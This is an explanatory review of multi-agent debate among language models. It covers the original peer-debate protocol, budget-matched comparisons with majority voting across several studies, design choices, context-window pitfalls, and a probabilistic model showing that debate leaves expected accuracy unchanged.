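# Multi-agent debate between language models: accuracy, cost, and fixed versus learned coordination

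## What is debate between copies of a model, and how does it work?

Multi-agent debate is a group of methods in which several copies of a language model work on the same question and respond to one another's output before the system returns a single result. The current methods date from 2023, when researchers began pasting one chat model's replies into another's prompt. People use them either to get a better answer than a single copy would give, or to help a judge, who may know less than the models, decide which of two answers to believe. Both uses are called debate, which causes a lot of confusion.

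A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge for both the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the same scores give about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at T = 2. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Debate between identical copies with identical prompts depends on this variation, because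 without it they would all give the same answer.

An agent is one running instance of a model, with its own prompt and context (the text it processes). Several agents may share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so "three agents" often means three separate conversations with one model. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It tends to help with arithmetic and logic because each new token depends on the text before it, and it lets other agents inspect the reasoning as well as the answer.

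The simplest way to use several copies of a model is voting, also called self-consistency, in which one model answers the question many times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Any claim that debate helps has to be tested against voting, since both methods use extra copies but only debate lets the copies read each other's answers.

### The protocol

Most later work starts from the protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in May 2023. In this peer debate, the agents have equal standing, and in the main experiments they also have the same weights and instructions.

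In each round, every agent produces one response. In round one, each agent receives only the question and writes its own solution. (Some descriptions number this step zero, so "two rounds" can mean different amounts of work.) In round two, a program copies the other agents' solutions into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer, with wording such as "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". Further rounds repeat this exchange. After the last round, the program returns the most common final answer.

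In the code that Du and colleagues released, each agent keeps its own earlier responses in its context, so it can compare them with the other agents' responses. In each round, all agents work from the previous round's answers, so no agent has the advantage of answering last. If all the final answers differ, the code keeps the first agent's. With N agents and R rounds, the model generates N × R responses, or six in the usual setting of three agents and two rounds.

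The following run is invented, but its sum, 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, comes from the paper. Agents A and B multiply first, getting 15 × 21 = 315 and 3 × 27 = 81, and answer 246. Agent C adds 12 and 15 before multiplying, gets 27 × 21 = 567, subtracts 81 and answers 486. In round two, A and B each read one solution that agrees with their own and one that does not, find the misplaced addition in C's working, and stay at 246. C reads two solutions that both multiply first, redoes the sum in that order and changes its answer to 246, which makes the final vote unanimous.

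A vote after round one would also have returned 246, by two to one, so the three extra responses corrected agent C without changing the result. Debate can improve on a vote only where the first-round majority is wrong or there is no majority. In one such example from Du and colleagues, three agents asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 first answered 236, −214 and 210. In round two all three gave the correct answer, 160, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. The paper reports many such cases but gives example transcripts rather than a count. The transcripts also don't show how much of the correction came from reading the other agents' responses, since an agent that simply tried the sum again might also have reached 160.

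An agent may correct only part of its answer after reading another agent's solution. In a word problem about a treasure chest, where the correct total was 595 gems, one agent first answered 225 and the other 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent adopted the right number of rubies but kept its own misreading of the number of emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 only in round three. Final agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Du and colleagues note that agents that are unsure of a fact, such as a scientist's country of birth, quickly settle on one version, which may be false.

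### What the first experiments found

Du and colleagues tested the protocol on six tasks, mostly using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Three tasks measured reasoning: sums like those above, grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and choosing a strong next move in a chess game, judged by the advantage that the chess engine Stockfish estimated. The other three measured factual accuracy: writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and naming a legal chess move. They compared debate with a single answer, a single agent that criticises and revises its own answer ("reflection"), and a majority vote.

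| Task | Single agent | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grade-school maths (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess, strength of move (engine score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
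| MMLU (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Chess, legal move (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate scores highest in every row, though the margins of error are wide. (Biographies have no voting score because free text offers no single answer to count.) The released code draws 100 questions for grade-school maths, so debate's lead over voting there amounts to four questions. If the ± figures are standard errors, as computed in the code, and the runs are independent samples, debate beats voting by more than twice the standard error of the difference only on the legal-move task. Its lead over a single agent is firmer and passes that threshold on four of the six tasks. These results also come from an early 2023 model that got a third of such sums wrong, so they are more useful as history of the method than as an estimate of what debate would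 add today.

The larger difficulty is matching the budget, which means giving both methods the same amount of computation. The choice of which quantity to hold equal matters a great deal. Suppose a question takes 30 tokens and every answer takes 100. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls and write 600 tokens. They read 90 tokens in the first round and 990 in the second, when each agent rereads the question and its own first answer along with the other two agents' answers. The total is 1,680 tokens. Six independent votes also take six calls and 600 written tokens, but only 180 tokens of reading, for a total of 780. Debate and the six-way vote therefore use the same number of calls and generated tokens, but debate uses more than twice as many total tokens. At equal total tokens, the vote could include twelve answers.

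The main results of Du and colleagues do not hold any of these quantities equal. Each debate produced six responses, while the single agent produced one. The paper does not state how many answers the majority vote pooled, but a note that the multi-agent results use three agents suggests three. Six linked responses therefore beat a smaller number of separate ones, but the main results do not establish whether linking them caused the improvement, which later studies examined directly. An appendix adds a closer comparison, with an ensemble of self-reflecting agents. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more computation than other ways of prompting, and that models of the time struggled to process the whole context as debates grew longer.

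### Better answers or better judging

In judged debate, two agents argue for and against an answer, and a separate judge, human or model, decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to check AI systems more capable than they are. Each debater is supposed to defend its side throughout, whereas debaters in peer debate have no side and are meant to change their answers.

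Peer debate and judged debate also have different measures of success. Peer debate succeeds if the group is right more often than the same model working alone, while judged debate succeeds if the judge is right more often with the debate than without it, or than with some other form of help. Suppose two strong models have read a long document and the judge has not. If their arguments raise the judge's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the debate is useful for supervision, even if either model alone would have scored 95%. It would still fail as a method of answering questions, since anyone who trusted the models could have asked one of them. Similarly, three equal agents may correct each other's arithmetic very well, but this would not show whether a weaker reader can spot the better of two skilled arguments. Results on one kind of debate therefore do not carry over to the other.

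Some systems use opposing debaters and a judge to get better answers, rather than to test whether a weaker party can supervise the debaters. The best-known early example is *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), which assigns debaters to affirmative and negative sides under a judge. According to Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, the judge rules after at most five rounds, and the assigned opposition is meant to remedy what Liang and colleagues call degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer comes up with nothing new by reflecting further on its own, even if the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement. Accuracy was highest when the demand was fairly strong but did not require dispute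 on every point.

### The main design choices

Designing a debate means choosing the number of agents and rounds, which agents read each other's output, and how to reach a final answer. Studies disagree on the best number of agents. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as they added agents, up to seven by Tillmann's account. Several other studies in Tillmann's review find three or four agents best, and one reports a marked drop in accuracy between five and ten, while others still find gains with eight or even twenty. An odd number avoids some ties. Gains from further rounds mostly level off between the second and the fourth, and in several studies accuracy then declines. Tillmann warns that many of these papers report no standard errors, so the exact peaks are not very reliable.

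The prompt also affects how long a debate lasts. Du and colleagues found their agents fairly agreeable, possibly because developers train chat models on human feedback. When the prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice", the agents took longer to agree and reached a better final consensus on grade-school maths.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of how people make the remaining choices. It reviews 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs, from searches that ended in July 2025. Its definition of debate requires an exchange among AI agents only, which excludes debates with human debaters but includes designs with a judge, so the figures mix peer debates with other kinds.

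Of the designs, 72.2% connect every agent to every other. Another 23.2% use a sparser pattern, such as a chain in which each agent reads only its predecessor, or a star in which one central agent collects everything. The pattern stays the same throughout the debate in 88.7% of designs. Agents respond simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. When agents take turns, an early speaker can anchor those who follow, which simultaneous rounds avoid, and few experimenters control for the order. Agents receive each other's messages word for word in 86.1% of designs and as summaries in 10.6%. Debates between copies of a single model appear in 81.5% of designs and debates between different models in 27.8%, with some studies trying both.

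The group decides the final answer in 52.3% of designs, and a judge decides it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% use a judge only if the group fails to agree. Motger and colleagues could identify a definite decision rule in only 97 of the designs. Of those, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% continue until the agents are unanimous (usually with a cap on rounds), and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. Smaller shares score the candidate answers, weight the votes (for instance, by each agent's stated confidence), or average numerical answers.

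The most common pattern is therefore close to the one Du and colleagues started with. Motger and colleagues attribute this to convention rather than systematic comparison. They point out that a single debate involves about a dozen such decisions, many of which authors leave unstated. Papers that reach different conclusions about whether debate works may well have tested different versions of it. Motger and colleagues add that authors rarely report accuracy together with the tokens or time a debate used.

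## Does debate beat a single model given the same budget?

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine responses, so the fair comparison is a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Most studies that make this or a similar comparison find that debate ties with or loses to the vote. A few find that debate does slightly better.

The number of votes matters because voting alone can raise accuracy a good deal. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting any yes-or-no question right, and its answers are independent of one another. A vote over three answers is then right 64.8% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 73.3% of the time. A nine-response debate that reached 70% would look ten points better than a single answer and about five points better than a three-way vote, yet the same nine responses would have done more good as votes. (Real gains from voting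 are usually smaller, because a model that misreads a question tends to misread it every time.)

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat other ways of pooling several answers, though the study covered only medical questions. In the same year, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent matched a debating group on three datasets when the problem was described to it in enough detail.

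### Debate against a vote

Zhang and colleagues then ran a much broader test of five debate methods, including the original protocol of Du and colleagues and the two-sided debate of Liang and colleagues, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). Each debate had a budget of about six model calls. They compared debate with one plain answer, one answer with a chain of thought, and a vote over several chains of thought.

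Debate often did worse than even a single chain of thought. None of the five debate methods was significantly better than it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The vote did better than the single chain of thought. On GPT-4o mini, average accuracy across the seven benchmarks whose answers a program can count was 74.0% for one plain answer, 77.7% for the debate method of Du and colleagues, 79.0% for one chain of thought and 80.4% for the vote.

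Some of that gap comes from the prompts. Two of the five methods, including the original one, don't tell their agents to reason step by step, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding the instruction improved both. But the other three already include it, and on GPT-4o mini they lost to the vote in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, where the original method also beat the vote, by 75.4% to 74.0%. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome. Debate did beat a single plain answer, which is a weaker baseline, in 34 of 45 cases on GPT-4o mini, so earlier papers could have reported large gains in good faith.

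*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used a smaller vote, which makes its result more convincing. Five agents answered each question, and the vote pooled only those five first answers. The debates continued for two, three or five more rounds, so a debate in which every agent revised its answer each round produced 15 to 30 responses. Debate had at least three times the budget, so it should have won easily if exchanging answers helped much.

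Debate did not beat the vote on average. Over seven tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best debate design and 76.9% with the vote. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Arithmetic accounts for Qwen's whole gap between the vote and debate, because the vote got 99% of it right and the best debate design only 76%. Without arithmetic, the two are practically tied for Qwen, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate, while for Llama the vote still leads by 2.3 points. Debate did better on some individual tasks, such as commonsense questions with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%). Longer debates tended to score lower. When every Qwen agent read every other agent's responses, the average fell from 73.8% after two exchanges to 70.5% after five.

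Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On grade-school maths, the best debate reached 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. On the other task, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both reached 86.7%. They also offer a proof that, for an idealised agent, discussion does not change the expected belief in the right answer.

### Twenty-three models and nine votes

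*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, covering 23 open-weight models from eleven developer families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The main debates follow the protocol of Du and colleagues, with three agents and three rounds. The control is a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, sampled with the same spread of temperatures. Each task has 100 problems (40 for biographies), which are the same for every method.

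| Task | One agent (%) | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds (%) | Nine votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean of these four | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate scores four points higher than a single agent, and voting scores slightly higher still. Debate and voting are statistically indistinguishable on the first three tasks, but voting scores 2.3 points higher on commonsense questions, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. On average, reading one another's answers did not measurably improve accuracy over voting, even though the debates processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

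The averages hide large differences between models. On grade-school maths, Mistral 7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with nine votes, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 78% with debate and 85% with nine votes. Some of this is noise, since each figure is based on only 100 problems, but debate could still help a particular small model. The single-agent scores also need care, because the protocol asks a lone agent to double-check its answer and some weak models do this badly. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% alone on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. This affects the comparison of debate with a single agent, but not with voting.

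Independent answers had a much larger lead on a fifth task, writing biographies of computer scientists. Of the claims that a panel of judge models could check, 55.6% were correct after debate and 64.6% in the control. Part of that lead is an artefact, because the control pools claims from nine biographies before scoring and the debate pools claims from only three, so one bad draft can affect the debate score more.

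Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of rounds, using ten teams of three different models. Pooled accuracy was 84.6% after one round, which is a vote over three answers, and 87.2% after two. It barely changed over the next three rounds (87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0%), so nearly all the benefit came with the first exchange of answers. Each round adds three more responses, so the 2.6-point gain in round two was not made on an equal budget. On commonsense questions, accuracy peaked in round two and then fell. The weakest teams changed most, rising from 61.5% to 74.2% in round two and then declining. In the same paper, using different personas or different models generally did not make debate worthwhile.

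### One agent that thinks for longer

Instead of taking a vote, a single agent could use its whole budget to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares such an agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers.

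Their case against teams starts from a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the messages are produced from C, perhaps with some randomness, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; X), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can leave out the sentence that contained the answer, but it can't supply a fact that the original lacked. It follows that the best possible predictor working from C makes no more errors than the best one working from M. Anyone who holds C could write the same messages and then apply the same rule to them.

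The theorem concerns ideal predictors, and Tran and Kiela limit their claim to agents that make perfect use of their context. Many problems, such as "what is 17 × 23?", already contain all the information needed to answer them, and the difficulty lies in working out the answer. In peer debate, each agent also sees the full question alongside the messages. The inequality gives a good reason to expect losses when agents hand partial results down a chain, but it does not show that debate must lose, which has to be tested by experiment.

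The experiments use FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Both contain "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on linking several facts. The models are Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other, and an aggregator writes the final answer. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps for a chain of workers. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. Of the other two designs, one solves subtasks in parallel and the other assigns specialist roles. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

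| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Debate (%) | Sequential team (%) | Ensemble with judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank from three points at 1,000 tokens to less than one at 10,000. Debate was the most consistently strong of the five team designs. It also beat the ensemble at most token limits, which is weak evidence that the exchange between agents helps, although having a judge choose one answer differs from taking a majority vote.

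The averages combine models with opposite results. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate beat the single agent 47.0% to 41.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lost 35.7% to 41.9% with the DeepSeek-trained Llama. Tran and Kiela suspected that Gemini was not using its full token budget as a single agent, so they prompted it to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. That raised the single agent's score to 45.5% in the same setting. In their analysis, a single agent is either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every limit above 100 tokens.

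Their token limit is a maximum that models need not reach. In the runs they examined closely with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens on its own and 480 to 570 in the sequential team. The single agent therefore tied or won with less thinking, which strengthens the case for it. Similarly, some of debate's lead on Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from extra thinking rather than the exchange.

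A single agent can lose its advantage when it can't use its context properly. The theorem allows for this because it compares the messages with the full context, not a damaged one. Tran and Kiela tested damaged contexts with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were close, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens gave a similar but weaker reversal. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it led throughout when they added irrelevant sentences. Breaking a task into steps thus seems to help most when misleading text is mixed in with useful text. These results come from one model and a sequential team, and Tran and Kiela did not run the same test on debate.

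### Results in favour of debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion more favourable to debate in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a paper from the ACL conference's student research workshop. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to debate because they used the conventional three agents and two rounds without checking whether that was a good use of the budget. They instead tried many settings of each method and looked for the highest accuracy at each level of estimated computing time. This estimate includes both the arithmetic and the time needed to move a model's weights out of memory.

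The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%. With a budget of up to about twenty times that of the single answer, the best vote scored 68.7% with ten samples, the best debate scored 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, and mixture-of-agents scored 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer independently, each agent in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a combined one, and a single aggregator writes the final answer after the last layer. Every agent here was the same model. Unlike debaters, these agents don't keep earlier exchanges in their context, so adding a layer doesn't lengthen what each one reads.

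Debate's lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions in 1,000, which could easily arise by chance unless the two methods differed on no more than about 40 questions. Each figure is also the best of several settings tried on the same questions, and debate had more chances of a lucky result because it has two quantities to adjust (agents and rounds) while voting has one. The 27-question lead of mixture-of-agents is stronger evidence. It suggests that letting a model read other answers can be worth the computation, even if debate is not the best way to do it. Debate made better use of computing time than voting only when it had more agents than rounds.

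*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports gains on a different kind of task, in which agents look at a product's picture and title and infer an attribute that the text does not state, such as the neckline of a dress. The test set contains 1,610 products, and the models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller models that can read images. Two copies of a model each choose from a list of options, explain whether they relied on the picture or the text, and reconsider after reading each other's reasons. Every model in the main table scored higher when debating than alone. GPT-4o improved by 0.2 to 3 points, depending on the type of product.

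Debate could plausibly help with images, since one agent may point out a detail that another missed. However, the reported gains are over a single answer, not over an equal number of votes. Huang and Caragea also found that most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, after which scores fluctuated. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern with text.

### Why the findings differ

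The choice of budget explains less of the difference between the two results than it might seem to. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote but took only 1.6 times as long, because a computer can process the tokens of a prompt together but must write new ones in sequence. A limit on total tokens is therefore the harshest test for debate, a limit on computing time is milder, and an equal number of responses is the most generous. Yet debate only tied under the most generous rule, with 23 models, and came out ahead under the stricter one that Wunderlich and colleagues used, so something else must explain the difference.

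The number of rounds may partly explain the difference. A debate with three agents and three rounds uses a third of its responses on the last round, which adds almost nothing, whereas the best debate in the workshop study stopped after two rounds. But Zhang and colleagues gave their debates only six calls, and the vote still did better.

Saturated benchmarks, on which models already answer almost everything correctly, can hide a difference in either direction. Of the 23 models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, 17 got every arithmetic problem right with both debate and voting, so the arithmetic results could hardly have shown which method was better. Harder questions leave more room for improvement. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often a single chain of thought solved them. Averaged over all their methods, using 15 to 20 times the budget raised accuracy from 94.4%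 to 96.6% on the easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. But harder questions alone don't give debate an advantage. On MMLU-Pro, where the workshop study found debate 1.3 points ahead, Ferreira and colleagues' 23 models, which were smaller, averaged 60.8% with debate and 62.8% with nine votes.

Model size may explain that contrast, but the evidence is thin. The workshop result comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, and debate compared best with a single model when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in that study. A more capable model may be better at recognising a sound argument in another model's answer. But debate clearly lost with the DeepSeek-trained Llama, which also has 70 billion parameters, and it showed no advantage with Qwen2.5-32B.

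### Transcripts that outgrow the context window

A debate can also lose because its transcript fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. The operator may set a lower limit to save memory. In a vote, each answer has its own short conversation, but a debate transcript grows with every round, and models that reason at length can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Once the transcript nearly fills the window, the model has no room to reply and returns an empty answer, which is marked wrong.

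Ferreira and colleagues found that small token windows had distorted their own comparison of debate with voting. Five of their models, all long reasoners, had windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, between 93% and 100% of the final answers in seven-agent debates on three tasks were blank. Initially, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points across 276 paired comparisons. After they reran the affected cases with a window of about 131,000 tokens, debate trailed by 0.06 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the larger window alone raised one Qwen3.5-27B result from 24% to 82%.

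As a rule of thumb, they recommend a context window of at least the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. Three agents, three rounds and 10,000 tokens a turn would need 90,000 tokens. With three agents that could each use about 40,000 tokens for reasoning, the prompts in round three reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, close to the largest window they could run.

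Limits on output can also distort the comparison in debate's favor. In a pilot on GPQA Diamond with seven models, debate led the vote by four points, and with all 23 models it still led by 3.2. The lead came from a setting that stopped eight of the reasoning models after 4,096 thinking tokens. Models answering independently often hit the limit mid-derivation, while debaters in later rounds could adopt another model's answer and finish early. With the full allowance restored, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. Two settings unrelated to the quality of the discussion had thus made debate look first worse and then better than the vote, each time by more than most of the differences in this literature. A gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence for either method unless the study counts blank and truncated answers.

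### The strongest current models

None of these six studies uses a frontier model released in 2026 to compare debate with an alternative given the same budget. The closest evidence comes from Tran and Kiela, who tested a series of Gemini versions on MuSiQue. As the models improved, the single agent matched or slightly outperformed the sequential team. Those runs did not limit thinking tokens or include debate.

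Ferreira and colleagues say they used small models because a frontier model near the top of a benchmark leaves debate nothing to improve, and because thousands of matched runs would cost too much. The expense is a real constraint, but the first reason applies to easy benchmarks rather than to strong models in general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed more than half of the four-step MuSiQue questions under every method. For small and mid-sized models on questions with a single checkable answer, a vote is the better default, and debates are best stopped after the second round. No one has yet tested whether the strongest models gain more from reading one another's answers on equal budgets.

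## Why would discussion add so little to a vote?

Voting makes a model more accurate when the errors in its separate attempts are independent, because wrong answers then rarely outnumber right ones. In the best-known mathematical model of peer debate, reading the other agents' answers does not change, on average, how likely each agent is to be right, but it makes their mistakes more alike.

### When voting works

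Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p. A majority vote over three independent answers is right when at least two are right, which happens with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432, the 64.8% given earlier. In a very large vote, the share of right answers settles near 60%, so the majority is almost always right.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong. At p = 0.4, a vote over three answers is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 26.7% of the time.

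With more than two possible answers, voting can improve accuracy even when the model is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% each, a vote among three responses with ties broken at random is right 44.8% of the time, and larger votes are right more often. But if the right answer stays at 40% and one tempting misreading accounts for 45% of responses, a large vote will pick the misreading.

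Choi and colleagues prove a version of this rule. Let Δ be the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival, K the number of possible answers and N the number of votes. When N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches certainty as N grows. The guarantee is weak for votes of a practical size. With two answers and 60% accuracy, Δ is 0.2 and the theorem does not apply until there are more than 50 votes. A second version covers any number of votes if the model is right more than half the time, but it guarantees only 16% accuracy for the nine-way vote that is actually right 73.3% of the time.

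Benchmarks mix questions on which voting helps with questions on which it hurts. If a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the rest, it averages 60%. Taking three votes per question raises the average to 62.4%, and taking nine gives 62.3%. A very large number of votes would lower it to 50%, because the majority would be right on every question in the first half and wrong on every question in the second. More votes can therefore reduce accuracy, even for a model that is right most of the time overall.

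### A model of agents that count answers

To analyse what discussion adds, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts (3, 2) behaves as if it had already seen three votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer a question, the agent draws a probability for each answer from this distribution, which represents its uncertainty. It then draws an answer using those probabilities, which represents the randomness of sampling. Averaged over both steps, the chance of each answer is its count divided by the total, so an agent with counts (3, 2) is right 60% of the time.

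When an agent reads a set of answers, including its own previous one, it adds one to the matching count for each. If three agents all gave the right answer in round one, each agent's counts would go from (3, 2) to (6, 2).

Let A be an agent's count for the right answer and S its total count, so that its belief in the right answer is p = A/S. The agent now reads n answers, of which C are right. Its new belief is

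p′ = (A + C)/(S + n).

Only C is uncertain. If the agents it reads have an average belief of p, the expected value of C is np. Since A = pS, the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Individual debates may move towards or away from the truth, but the average across debates stays the same after any number of rounds.

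The derivation assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read one another, as in the original protocol of Du and colleagues, meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. An agent that rereads only its own answers also meets it, so in this model reflecting alone gains nothing on average either.

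The assumption can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with counts (1, 1) and reading its own answer and those of its two neighbours. If only the first agent answers correctly, then after one exchange that agent and its neighbours each have a belief of 0.4 in the right answer, while the agent opposite, which saw no right answer, has 0.2. In the next exchange, the opposite agent's expected belief rises to 0.25, but that of its two neighbours falls to 0.375 because they read its answers. The group's expected average stays at 0.35, so when the assumption fails, belief can shift between agents without bringing the group closer to the truth.

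### Three agents, worked through

Suppose three agents each start with counts (3, 2). Their first vote is right 64.8% of the time, as calculated above. After one exchange, each agent's counts total 5 + 3 = 8, and its belief depends on how many of the three first answers were right.

| Right answers in round one | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
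| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Weighted average | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The last column applies the three-vote formula to each new belief. The average belief is 0.064 × 0.375 + 0.288 × 0.5 + 0.432 × 0.625 + 0.216 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as at the start. The new vote is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than the first.

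The vote gets worse because the agents have all read the same three answers. If those answers are mostly wrong, all three agents lean the wrong way together, so their second answers are less useful as checks on one another. The chance that all three agree rises from 28.0% to 31.4%, while each agent's accuracy stays at 60%.

The gap is wider when debate and voting use the same number of responses. Two rounds of debate produce six responses, and a vote over six independent answers is right 68.3% of the time when ties are broken at random. After a third round, the debate's vote is right 63.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a vote over nine independent answers.

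The theorem concerns a single agent's belief, and the accuracy of a vote can change even when that belief does not. If the agents start at (2, 3) and are usually wrong, one exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. In both cases the exchange moves the vote's accuracy back towards that of a single agent. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that Choi and colleagues proved debate cannot surpass a majority vote in expectation, which is somewhat stronger than the theorem.

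### How well the model fits real debates

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents, before any vote, over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, it changed by about one point or less on four of the seven tasks. On the other three, it fell from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on grade-school maths and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. They describe the curves as essentially flat, which understates the drop on formal logic.

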